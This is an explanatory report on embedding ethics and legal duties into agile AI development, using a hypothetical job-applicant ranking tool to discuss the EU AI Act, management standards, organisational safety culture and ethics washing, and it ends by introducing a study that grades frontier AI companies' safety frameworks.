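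The same gap can also lead to missed opportunities. Gogoll describes a product owner who knows that many people on a job platform care for relatives, but not how the platform ranks them. The product owner cannot see that the ranking penalises career gaps, and so will not think of a design that treats care work as relevant experience.

### Scheduled pauses

To counter the effects of short cycles, Gogoll proposes repeating the work of Sprint 0 throughout the project. These "ethical interrupts" would regularly stop normal work and make the team return to basic questions. For the ranking tool, team members might ask whether they would have agreed at the start to build something that rejects people automatically.

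This is a good response to gradual drift, because the team would compare the tool with its original purpose instead of with last month's version. With a fixed schedule, nobody has to be brave enough to call for a pause. But if the same eight people meet with the same concepts, they may overlook the same things each time, so they would need to invite applicants or someone else who sees the tool differently. The team would also need the authority to change the plan, or at least a manager in the room who has it.

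A fixed schedule can be slow, however. If the team pauses every six sprints, or twelve weeks, a harmful change will on average go unexamined for six weeks. A tool that handles 5,000 applications a week would process 30,000 in that time. The team could also pause after particular events, such as adding a new data source, client or automatic action. Hundt and colleagues similarly suggest questions that a team must answer before a project moves to its next phase, including whether a simpler approach would do and whether to pause, rework or wind down the project.

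Gogoll reports no trial of ethical interrupts, and none seems to have been published. In 2025, Olson and colleagues still listed ethical checkpoints in agile methods as a subject for future work, and in July 2026 *From Ethical Values to Process Quality in Agile Software Engineering* (2026) proposed another framework for everyday ethical reflection. The time required is a poor excuse for the lack of trials, because one day every six sprints is only 1 working day in 60. A company with 25 teams could introduce the interrupts in about half of them and compare the two groups' decisions.

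## How do legal duties and standards reach a team's daily work?

ECCOLA cards, critical friends, ethical interrupts and the IEEE 7000 standard are all voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act is binding. It came into force in August 2024, and its most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include software that filters or ranks job applicants. If the company behind the ranking tool sold it in the EU, that company would be the provider and the employer using the tool would be the deployer. Both would have legal duties, though most do not apply yet.

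The Act regulates the systems that companies put on the market and mostly leaves companies to decide how to build them. Article 2, as printed in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts research, testing and development before release, apart from tests in real-world conditions. But a provider must have its technical documentation ready before release and must manage risks throughout the system's life. A team that first thinks about these duties in its last sprint would have to reconstruct decisions that nobody wrote down, such as leaving one branch out of the training data.

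*Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (Schrader, Schön and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the decisions a team has to make for itself. The Act does not specify whether the list of risks belongs in the backlog or beside it, or whether transparency duties should change the user story template. It also does not specify whether the product owner, the whole team or someone else answers for human oversight. The Act leaves these decisions open for good reason, since the same rules cover hospital suppliers, banks and start-ups, which work in very different ways. The drawback is that people who are not lawyers end up interpreting the law.

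### Two duties on the backlog

Article 9 of the EU AI Act, whose current text is reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must evaluate and reduce these risks, and keep repeating the process. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who makes that judgement.

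Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

The table follows both duties to the ranking tool's backlog. The entries are only one possible reading of the law.

| | Risk management (Article 9) | Human oversight (Article 14) |
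|---|---|---|
| What the provider must achieve | Find, reduce and keep reviewing risks | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system |
| What the Act leaves open | What to measure and how much risk is acceptable | What the overseers see and how much time they get |
| Backlog entry | "As an applicant who took time off to care for a relative, I want the tool to judge my ability, so that I have a fair chance of an interview" | "As a recruiter, I want to see some applications from below the cut-off, so that I can notice when the tool is wrong" |
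| Acceptance criterion | Equally qualified carers reach the shortlist at least 90% as often as other applicants | Each week the recruiter sees 20 random low-ranked applications and can move any of them up |
| Question for the sprint review | Which risks have changed since the last version, and who accepted the ones that remain? | When did a recruiter last overrule the tool, and why? |

Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. This prevents a team like the benefits agency's from choosing its pass rule after seeing the results, but a team can still choose a lenient threshold. Thresholds must be appropriate to the system's purpose, so a regulator could object to 60% for the ranking tool, though the Act gives no figure to compare it with.

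Oversight is harder to test. A recruiter who reads only the top 100 of 1,000 applications can overrule the tool about those 100, but never sees the people it rejected. The weekly sample helps, but if the recruiter never moves anyone up, either the tool is very good or the recruiter has stopped looking. To find out which, the team could run a trial that hides 20 strong applications among the low-ranked ones and count how many the recruiter moves up. If the recruiter moves up only six, the oversight misses 70% of the errors it is supposed to catch. The system would still meet the acceptance criterion in the table, which only requires that the recruiter can see and move applications.

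The Act does less for the environment. Article 1 includes environmental protection among its aims, and the instructions for use must state what computing resources a system needs. Neither provision sets an energy limit, so teams choose whether to add one to their Definition of Done.

### Later deadlines and a weaker training duty

The high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the ranking tool, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), set these dates. It came into force on 27 July 2026, as reported in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Schrader and colleagues' paper, published in August 2026, still gives the old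 date of 2 August 2026.

The paper also puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. That maximum applies to uses of AI that the Act prohibits. The maximum for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of turnover.

The lawmakers said the delay was partly due to technical standards arriving late. A company that follows an officially recognised "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. The lawmakers concluded that without such standards, compliance would cost too much to justify keeping the original date. In doing so, they came close to admitting that the legal text alone gives companies too little to work from.

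The amended Act also treats older systems leniently. If a stand-alone system is already on the market when the duties take effect, they generally apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A team that releases a new version every two weeks may find it hard to tell when a change has become significant. The ranking tool's drift from sorting applications to rejecting people adds up to a significant change, but no single sprint obviously crossed the line. To know when the duties apply, the team would have to compare each version with the one on the market when they took effect. A company that would rather not know could compare each version only with last month's and miss the cumulative change.

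The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, which has applied since February 2025 to all providers and deployers, whatever the risk of their systems. The article covers AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its dangers. Originally, organisations had to take measures to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of it, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Lawmakers wanted to reduce the burden on organisations, especially smaller firms.

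*AI literacy*, guidance from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that Article 4 requires no standard course, certificate or AI officer. The regulator still advises organisations to record their training, because a lack of literacy that leads to harm could count as a breach of their duty of care. A company can probably satisfy the new wording with a course that teaches its developers very little. The Act is stricter about high-risk systems, whose deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. That duty, too, now starts in December 2027 at the earliest.

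### Twelve items for agile teams

Schrader and colleagues tried to work out what the Act means for agile teams in general, so that each team would not have to do it alone. They rated the relevance of all 113 articles to a team's work as high, medium or low in three respects: technical matters such as data and monitoring, the legal duties of providers and deployers, and the organisation of roles and processes. They counted an article as highly relevant if it rated high in any respect, and they rated doubtful cases medium. The highly relevant articles were mostly Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 50, on transparency.

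The researchers then matched these articles with problems that agile teams had reported in earlier studies, such as unclear responsibility for AI. They used the matches to create 12 items in five clusters, with each item meant to fit into a meeting or document that teams already have. Eleven practitioners rated each item from 1 to 5 on how clear, relevant and feasible it was. The table gives the median ratings. A working agreement is a team's written rules for how its members work together.

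| Cluster | Item | Clear | Relevant | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles and responsibilities | Assign responsibility for AI explicitly | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | Record it in the working agreement or Definition of Done | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Risk and quality | Check and document data quality continuously | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | Identify, assess and document AI risks repeatedly | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| | Have people review AI output regularly | 5 | 5 | 5 |
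| Transparency | Document work so that AI's influence is traceable | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| | Be open about AI's influence in regular meetings | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Monitoring | Discuss regulatory changes in retrospectives | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| | Set up a procedure for checking compliance | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Sandboxes | Try AI systems in a sandbox before real use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | Discuss the results in reviews or retrospectives | 4 | 4 | 4 |
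| | Document the use of the sandbox | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The practitioners found the items clear and mostly relevant. They rated documenting AI's influence and discussing regulation in retrospectives as the least feasible, but the typical rating for these was 3, which is neutral, so the typical respondent did not consider them impossible. One manager objected that regulation needs coordination across the organisation and can't be sorted out in one team's retrospective. This seems right, because a team that notices a rule change in a retrospective still can't decide how the whole company should interpret it.

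The researchers also interviewed all 11 practitioners, for half an hour on average, in October and November 2025. They describe resistance to additional meetings or roles as the strongest signal, and attribute it to eight of the 11. Separate compliance meetings would be the first thing dropped when a deadline approached. One would expect busy people to object to extra meetings when a researcher asks about them. Participants also rejected leaving compliance to the product owner, the Scrum master or a compliance officer alone, although one suggested "AI champions" to coordinate it. A team can reject a lone compliance officer and still name one person who must answer for each decision.

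A more serious problem is that no lawyer checked the items. The researchers derive the item on AI's influence from Articles 11 and 13, but those articles mainly cover documenting the AI system itself for regulators and deployers. Neither directly requires a team to mark which of its user stories or code an AI tool helped to write. Two interviewees made this distinction between developing AI and developing with AI. The item, one of the two that practitioners found hardest, may therefore not be a legal duty for most teams.

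The sandbox items have a similar flaw. Practitioners who thought it feasible to try every system in a sandbox first were probably picturing an ordinary test environment. In the Act, a regulatory sandbox is a controlled programme that a public authority sets up so that companies can try out systems under supervision. EU countries have until August 2027 to open one.

The sample was also very small, and recruited largely through two of the researchers' professional networks. Most participants were agile coaches, managers or consultants, and none was a data scientist or compliance specialist. One researcher coded all the interviews, and nobody else checked the coding. Above all, the study collected opinions and did not follow any team that adopted the items, so it cannot show that the items change decisions, let alone make a system comply.

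### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, applies to the organisation as a whole. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its work on AI. Top management must adopt an AI policy and assign roles and authority. The organisation must make sure that staff are competent and know the policy. It must also assess how its systems could affect people and society, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. The standard also lists controls, including a way for staff to report concerns. An organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

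The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. One of the framework's four functions, Govern, deals with the organisation, while the other three (Map, Measure and Manage) deal with particular risks. Under Govern, an organisation should document who is responsible for what, train its staff and partners, and hold executives responsible for decisions about AI risk. Govern covers culture in more depth than ISO/IEC 42001 does. It recommends that policies encourage critical thinking and a "safety-first" mindset, and that teams discuss risks openly and take account of outside feedback.

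An organisation can pay an independent auditor to certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, whereas NIST offers no certificate for its framework. The auditor examines documents, checks a sample of records and interviews staff. A certificate is therefore more reliable than a company's own assurance as evidence that responsibilities are written down and that people carry out at least some of the routines. But it may cover only part of the company, and it certifies the management system, not the products. The company with the ranking tool could assess the tool's effect on carers, record that it accepts the risk, follow every procedure and get its certificate while the tool continued to disadvantage carers.

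Culture is especially hard to audit. An auditor can easily confirm that a policy on critical thinking exists, but it is much harder to learn whether the data scientist's colleagues felt able to object in the stand-up.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove compliance with the AI Act. Only harmonised standards give a legal presumption of conformity, and ISO/IEC 42001 was not written for the Act. Providers of high-risk systems will need a quality management system that meets Article 17 of the Act, including a description of who is responsible for what. The Omnibus lets them scale this system to their size, provided that the level of protection stays the same.

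### Does the law bring resources or paperwork?

The best argument for regulation is that it can give work on values a deadline and a budget. Specialists who rely on persuasion are overruled to meet the launch date, but a product owner can't postpone a legal duty to a later sprint. Privacy law is a precedent, since it is probably why practitioners put privacy first. Deng and colleagues argue that companies may build up their capacity before a regulation applies if they expect it. If so, the Omnibus has weakened the incentive to prepare early, because companies that hired people to be ready for August 2026 spent the money 16 months sooner than necessary, while those that did nothing saved it.

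How strong the lever is depends on enforcement. Suppose a small company has a turnover of €40 million. For small and medium-sized firms the maximum fine is the lower of the two ceilings, so here it is 3% of turnover, or €1.2 million. If the chance of receiving that fine is 5%, the expected cost is €60,000. If fixing the tool's treatment of carers costs €150,000, a company that cared only about fines would leave it alone until the chance rose above 12.5%. (Only the ceilings come from the Act.)

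Besides imposing fines, regulators can order a system off the market, which could end all the company's revenue from the tool. Pressure from customers may matter even more, because once employers have duties of their own as deployers, they have a reason to demand test results before they buy. The client who was pleased with the ranking tool in the sprint review might start asking how it treats people with career gaps, and agile teams are good at responding to clients.

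Companies may respond to legal duties and standards with documents and rules that do little for anyone. Neumann, Bischof and colleagues (2026), in *Between Policy and Practice*, found examples of this in three German organisations, which they refer to by pseudonyms. They interviewed 17 people between March and May 2025 about using generative AI at work and read the organisations' internal guidelines.

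One of the three, a software company with about 150 employees, had the most formal policy. It sorted AI tools by the AI Act's risk levels, listed approved tools, and allowed staff to use AI-generated content only after two authorised people had reviewed it and approved it by email. The researchers judged this rule unworkable because two reviews for every snippet of code would bring work to a halt. Staff used ChatGPT more than any other tool, although it was not on the approved list. In the policy, the company also promised at least two training sessions a year. Some interviewees had never heard of them, and others said the sessions only explained the policy.

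ChatGPT was also unapproved at a large carmaker's software site, where developers had an informal understanding that they used it in their "private time". The third organisation, a consultancy with eight employees, had a ChatGPT licence and hardly any formal rules, so people relied on their own judgement.

This study covers what people do as well as what they notice, but its evidence comes mostly from their own accounts, and the researchers did not measure how often anyone broke the rules. It also concerns developers' use of AI tools, not whether the products they build comply with the law. Three of its researchers also worked on the study by Schrader and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent.

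The company also invented the two-person rule. The Act requires two people to check a result only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, and even then it allows exceptions. It has no such rule for code. The company seems to have responded to legal uncertainty by writing a rule that was stricter than the law and that its staff could not follow. Such uncertainty may be common. In *AI and Agile Software Development*, Zhang, Herda and colleagues (2025) report asking workshop participants to vote on their worst frustrations with governance and compliance. Eight of the 15 who voted chose unclear boundaries for data privacy and protection.

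The case studies are therefore stronger evidence against badly translated rules than against regulation itself. Deng and colleagues similarly urge lawmakers to write rules that companies can implement and to prioritise substantive accountability over procedure. How companies respond will depend largely on what regulators check. If regulators ask only for the ranking tool's list of risks, the easiest response is to write a good list, but fixing the tool may be easiest if they rerun the test for carers on fresh applications.

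## How does organisational culture support or defeat these measures?

Two companies could face the same law, run the same fairness test and hold the same retrospectives, and still treat applicants very differently. In one, a data scientist who mentions that the tool ignores a whole branch gets a reply and a day to look into it. In the other, someone responds with a joke about how long the meeting is taking, and the data scientist says nothing next time.

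*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes researchers who worked with a technology organisation on its responsible AI processes. They had planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits. After sitting in on governance and project meetings, they concluded that the more pressing problem was that practitioners felt little connection to these tools and resisted using them. The study covered a single organisation, and two of the five people formally interviewed were champions from the governance team, who might be quick to see their colleagues as resistant.

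Culture can support or defeat a measure by at least five routes. The table applies them to the ranking tool's fairness test.

| Route | Where culture supports the test | Where culture defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| What leaders reward | Fixing the tool's treatment of carers counts towards promotion | Only the release date counts |
| Whether bad news travels upward | An executive reads the tester's own account of the failure | Each manager softens it until the executive reads "on track" |
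| Whether a concern can stop a release | The release waits for an answer | The team records the concern and releases anyway |
| Who gets hired and promoted | People who have challenged a bad decision can rise | Only people who never delay anything rise |
| How colleagues treat errors | They ask why nobody caught the missing branch | They ask whose fault it was |

### Safety culture and psychological safety

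Safety culture is the shared norms and habits that decide whether people notice, report and act on risk. The idea comes from research on hazardous industries. Frank Guldenmund, who reviewed that research in 2000, treated safety culture as the part of an organisation's culture that affects how much people's attitudes and behaviour raise or lower risk. On this view, every company has a safety culture, even if it is a bad one. The sociologist Susan Silbey puts more weight on power. In Kroll and colleagues' summary of her work, culture is the norms, meanings and practices through which people work out the right way to act, and it reflects who has had power in the past.

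Psychological safety is a narrower concept, which Amy Edmondson studied in work teams in the 1990s. She defined it as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as asking a basic question, admitting an error or disagreeing. Many later studies link it to learning and sharing information. But Kroll and colleagues note that studies of inclusive and psychologically safe teams measure productivity and profit more often than safety.

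*Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), the newest large survey on psychological safety and AI, doesn't fill that gap because it covered employees' use of AI tools, not the values in the products they build. Among 2,257 employees of a global consulting firm, those who felt safer were more likely to use AI tools in their work. Among those who used the tools, feeling safer did not predict using them more often or having used them for longer. Someone can feel safe enough to try a new ranking tool without feeling safe enough to tell a client that it is unfair. One statement in the questionnaire, about whether teammates raise concerns about plans, comes closer to measuring whether people feel safe speaking up, but the researchers averaged it with ten others.

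Psychological safety can also make a team look worse. If a team that makes 20 errors a month becomes less afraid to report them, and reports 12 instead of 4, its recorded errors triple although its work is no worse. If a manager rewards low error counts, people will soon go back to reporting only 4.

### The night before the Challenger launch

Feeling safe enough to speak doesn't guarantee that speaking will change anything. On 27 January 1986, the night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers argued against launching in an emergency teleconference between NASA and Morton Thiokol, its contractor for the booster rockets. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets would fail in the cold. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

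*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses the Challenger disaster to explain how competent people come to accept a known danger. The term comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the disaster and describes how people gradually redefine a departure from safety norms as normal because nothing terrible follows. Engineers had documented damaged O-rings on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The launch had also been delayed several times. Eventually, people who wanted another delay had to prove the launch unsafe, whereas previously someone had to prove it safe.

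Barkett and colleagues go a little too far when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Challenger's last flight was the 25th shuttle mission. If every mission had carried a 20% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 0.5%, so the record was evidence against a risk that high. But with a 4% risk, the chance would have been 38%. No one could tell from the record whether the shuttle was very safe or would kill a crew every 25 flights on average.

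A clean record is even weaker evidence for the ranking tool than for the shuttle. Everyone can see a shuttle explode, but a carer whom the tool rejects unfairly gets the same email as everyone else it rejects and rarely learns why. The tool could disadvantage carers in ten releases in a row without anyone complaining.

In Vaughan's account, the managers who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe. If so, more honest managers would have made the same mistake. Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend changing how organisations handle objections. Someone should record each safety objection, answer it in writing and take it to people outside the management chain that is under pressure to launch. Each new system should also require its own evidence of safety, whatever happened with the last one.

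### Rush, bad news, incentives and blame

Kroll and colleagues find similar conditions, including constant time pressure, in many other disasters and argue that the AI industry has not learned from them. At Chernobyl, operators delayed a safety test late into the night so that the reactor could keep supplying factories trying to meet end-of-quarter quotas. The late shift then ran the test without recognising the danger. They also cite the submarine USS Scorpion, which sank after the US Navy had cut safety-critical work from an overhaul to return it to service sooner. This is weaker evidence, because investigators never established why the submarine sank.

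Organisations also suppress bad news, sometimes after it has reached the right people. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, and responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in a run by depositors. If the ranking tool failed a fairness test, its team could similarly adjust the definition of "equally qualified" until the gap disappeared.

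Misplaced incentives contributed to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing, under pressure from a new Airbus model, modified an old design because this was faster and cheaper and spared airlines costly simulator training. The new version needed software that could push the aircraft's nose down. During development, Boeing gave this software more authority and made it depend on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable, much as each step looked reasonable when the ranking tool went from sorting applicants to rejecting them.

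Finally, organisations push responsibility down to whoever operates the system. If a medical chatbot recommends a harmful combination of drugs, the hospital may blame the nurse who missed it. A company selling the ranking tool can do the same by telling recruiters that the final decision is theirs, then sending them 1,000 applications to review by Friday.

These cases show how such conditions can lead to disaster but not how often they do, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly every software company has deadlines, and many rush without hurting anyone. Culture also doesn't explain every failure. Kroll and colleagues describe a US healthcare model that used past spending as a proxy for how ill patients were. Black patients had cost less to treat for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers worried about bias but did not realise their proxy was causing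 it. A braver or less hurried team might still have missed this if nobody on it knew that spending differed by race.

### What companies reward

Evidence from inside AI companies is less dramatic but more relevant to teams like the one building the ranking tool. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations about their responsible AI work. Eleven volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs, and many had trouble getting credit for it in performance reviews. Employers most often measured people on work that brought in revenue. Some also rewarded complex technical solutions whether or not the problem needed them, which discourages teams from proposing a simpler model or none at all.

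The interviews date from late 2019, and some companies have since created paid posts and included documentation in performance targets. But a paid specialist can face the same problem. Ali and colleagues quote an intern at a company that made its money by keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that slowing the product down to prevent harm would cost less than leaving it unchanged. He didn't think he had seen any evidence that strong while he was there, so the company carried on as before. As with Challenger, only the people urging caution had to prove their case.

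Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, examined what has persuaded companies to give responsible AI higher priority. They interviewed 16 practitioners from 13 companies in mid-2023. All 16 mentioned fear of bad press, and six said it helped to have examples of other companies' public failures. Nearly all brought up legal compliance.

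Fear of bad press leads organisations to protect mainly the values whose violation would make the news. One participant easily won support for privacy assessments and bias testing, but found accountability, transparency and effects on workers "murkier". An employer worried about the press will probably test whether the ranking tool discriminates before asking how it affects recruiters' jobs.

Practitioners also win support by presenting values as good for business. When one team wanted as much data as possible, a practitioner told them that a more transparent product would get people to talk more, and so produce more data. This argument gives the team a reason to be transparent, but also encourages it to collect more personal information. The approach works best when values and profit coincide, and support can fade when money is short. Three participants said that hiring freezes had left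 staff overstretched, which made responsible AI work easier to neglect.

Wang and colleagues recruited practitioners who knew how their companies set priorities and asked them what had worked in getting executives' attention and funding. The answers are informed, but they are the practitioners' own explanations of why executives agreed, and nobody checked whether the extra money made any product fairer.

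### What people feel able to criticise

Rewards also affect what people say in meetings. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what they call a "license to critique", or how free team members feel to raise ethical objections. They recruited three teams from two companies and one group of activists, 16 people in total. Each group played a card game about how imagined technologies could go wrong. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players about how the game differed from their usual discussions.

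Teams in the companies often declined to deal with a concern by calling it out of scope, without denying that it was real. One participant said that attempts to raise the climate impact of large language models fell on "deaf ears", because colleagues had been told to use the models. Appeals to the same value can work in another company. A participant in the study by Wang and colleagues found that linking responsible AI to sustainability was the best way to win support, since executives had already made environmental commitments.

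Internal ethics tools also narrowed the discussion. They focused on specific questions, such as whether a model used demographic data, and left less room to discuss a product's wider effects on society. A checklist can therefore help a worried developer with the problems it lists but make other problems harder to raise. If the ranking tool's checklist covers error rates for carers, someone who questions whether people should be ranked at all may be told that the meeting isn't for that.

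Who was in the room also affected what people said. One participant felt freer during the game because nothing they said could affect next month's pay. Another discussed privacy and fairness with the whole team, but raised the loss of jobs to AI only with some colleagues. A woman whom others had called too negative was saving her objections for the issues she felt most strongly about. One team played with its manager and reported speaking freely. This may well be true, since its members' job was to evaluate products for ethical problems, but few people would tell researchers that they held back in front of a manager who was in the same study.

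The corporate sample was only 12 people, all from teams that already discussed AI ethics, and many other teams were reluctant to give the researchers access. Ordinary product teams may be more guarded. Widder and colleagues doubt that such games change products directly, but the games may help employees find allies.

Being allowed to criticise an AI system is also different from being able to stop its release. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held, several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to have a veto that nobody could overrule. Practice is far from this. One of Wang and colleagues' participants said, "We try not to be a gate," explaining that specialists who demand too much get ignored. Influencing a product's design may be enough to fix its error rates, but it helps little when the company should not build the product at all.

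Vetoes can also block sound releases by mistake. If ten people each hold a veto, and each independently blocks 5% of sound releases, together they will block about 40% of them. A veto that applies only when a system misses a standard agreed in advance would cause fewer mistakes, but it would not cover harms that nobody had thought of when setting the standard.

### Ethics washing

If criticism cannot affect a release, a company can have a large ethics programme and still build the same products it would have built without one. Ethics washing means using visible ethical activity to improve a company's reputation without changing what it builds. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes ethics in such cases as a "reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". The company publishes its principles, but release dates and partnerships determine the product. *Ethics Suppression in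 AI Development* (2026) similarly describes formal governance that often has little connection to product decisions.

Ali and colleagues explain this with decoupling, an idea from organisational sociology that can take two forms. In the first, people don't follow the policy. For instance, the ranking tool's company promises a fairness review of every system, but nobody reviews the tool. In the second, people follow the policy but it makes no difference. A specialist spends two weeks on the review, finds that the tool disadvantages carers and files a report, and the company still releases the tool on the planned date. The second form is harder to spot because the specialist has done real work.

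One of their interviewees, a director at a large technology company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He said the company was well managed and ethical problems rarely surfaced. Yet academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The fairness team had no part in how he ran his products, and he did not seem to think anything was missing.

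Executives may sincerely set up an ethics programme but never give it the authority to delay a launch. Ali and colleagues find "ethics washing" too simple a description of the companies they studied, because ethics workers there sometimes changed products by persuading colleagues. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a weak programme from a cynical one, and the applicants would fare no better under the weak one.

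Publicity is a poor guide to how much a company does on responsible AI, because it can overstate or understate the work. A participant in the study by Wang and colleagues said that companies compete to look responsible without any agreement on how much is enough, so they don't have to do much. Another said that their company was working on responsible AI but kept quiet about it and avoided anything visible, for fear that journalists would criticise the attempt.

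A company would learn more by tracking what happens to a programme's recommendations. It could count how many its reviewers made in a year, how many the product teams carried out, and how many releases waited for a fix. A low adoption rate might mean that the advice was bad, so someone would also have to read a sample of the recommendations. Without these counts, the company has little basis for claiming that the programme affects its products.

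### Can a company install a better culture?

Kroll and colleagues warn against the natural response to all this, which is a culture programme with a values statement, training and perhaps a new slogan. They cite Silbey's criticism that engineers treat culture as something they can install, like an operating system. Norms grow out of how an organisation has treated people over many years, so a training course on speaking up will not persuade employees who remember a colleague being punished for it.

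In a case study by Hussain and colleagues, a public organisation's IT unit had a Cultural Handbook with five core values, but people at its planning events rarely named any values. Interviewees still wanted more measures of this kind, including a more thorough induction that would give new employees the handbook and explain it. They also wanted leaders to set an example, since values rarely take hold when managers just issue them as orders. Hussain and colleagues expect such changes to be expensive and to provoke strong reactions.

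Despite this warning, deliberate change can work. Kroll and colleagues cite research in which team training substantially improved safety by helping people overcome hierarchy and rigid roles. They also admire site reliability engineering, with its agreed limits on unreliability. Both gave people something they could do, such as overrule a senior colleague or hold back a new feature. Even then, a junior pilot's decision to override a captain will stand only if the airline is willing to pay for a diverted flight.

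A premortem works in a similar way but takes less effort. Before a release, the team imagines that the project has failed and lists possible reasons. Someone with doubts about the ranking tool can voice them without seeming disloyal, because everyone has to think of a reason.

Kroll and colleagues argue that exercises such as premortems work only within a safety culture. This may be right, but it is hard to test because they can attribute any success to a strong culture and any failure to a weak one. To test it, researchers would have to measure culture first, predict which teams would benefit, and then see whether those teams changed more of their decisions.

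### Hiring for values fit

If changing employees' norms is hard, a company could hire people who already share the right ones, as several of Hussain and colleagues' interviewees suggested. One manager said that software embodying human values has to start with "the people you hire", and a developer thought shared values were hard to foster unless people brought them from the start. Hussain and colleagues recommend hiring for "values-fit", followed by a thorough induction.

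The proposal has some appeal because a team that already cares about equal treatment needs less persuading to test for it. Colleagues are also more likely to understand a developer who points out the missing branch. Shared norms also survive reorganisations that separate a specialist from the colleagues they know.

However, interviewers can easily mistake similarity for shared values. A candidate who went to their university and laughs at the same jokes feels like a good fit. Hiring this way is roughly like using the ranking tool, which scores applicants by their resemblance to the firm's best performers, and carers with career gaps could lose out again.

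A team of similar people may also overlook the same problems. Kroll and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. Most are far less accurate on darker skin, but earlier studies had judged the error acceptable. The US regulator issued a formal alert only in 2021, after work largely by Black engineers, who make up 5% of US engineers. The example suggests a link between diversity and safety, but Kroll and colleagues concede that the link needs more empirical study.

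The values a company hires for also matter. Ali and colleagues mention technology companies whose official values include moving fast. Hiring for fit there would select people who dislike delays, the opposite of what Hussain and colleagues' interviewees wanted. Even a commitment to fairness can discourage dissent if colleagues treat criticism of the product as an accusation that they are unfair.

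A company could reduce these risks by defining values fit narrowly. It could require a few commitments, such as taking harm to outsiders seriously, and otherwise look for people with different backgrounds and opinions. Interviewers could ask candidates about a decision they opposed and what they did about it. No study cited here has tested whether this approach, or hiring for values fit in general, leads to better product decisions.

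Promotion may matter more than hiring, because existing employees can see who gets promoted. If a company passes over a tester who delayed a ranking tool to fix how it treated carers, and promotes the product owner who wanted to release it without waiting for the fix, new recruits will learn that the company values speed over fairness, whatever the interviewers asked them.

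## What is known about safety culture at frontier AI companies?

Outsiders have to judge the culture of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, from indirect evidence. They usually can't see who gets promoted after delaying a release, for example, though employees can.

| What outsiders can see | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | What the company promised, and when it changed the promise | Whether anyone keeps it |
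| Reorganisations | Which team lost its leader or its independence | Whether other teams took over its work |
| Departures | That well-informed people wanted to leave, or that the company wanted them gone | How many of those who stayed agree with them |
| Leaks and sworn testimony | What people wrote or did on particular occasions | How typical those occasions were |
| Outside ratings | How companies compare on the same evidence | Whatever companies keep to themselves |

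### Grading twelve safety frameworks

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks companies had published, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

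Three of the criteria concern culture. "Tone from the top" is about whether leaders commit to managing risk. "Risk culture" covers measures, such as training and drills, that make staff think about risk in their daily work. "Speak-up culture" is about whether staff can report problems anonymously and without retaliation.

A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 10% if it only acknowledges the criterion and 100% if it makes an exemplary commitment, with steps at 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. A commitment worded "we may" scores lower than one worded "we will". One researcher scored the governance criteria, which include culture, and two others reviewed the scores.

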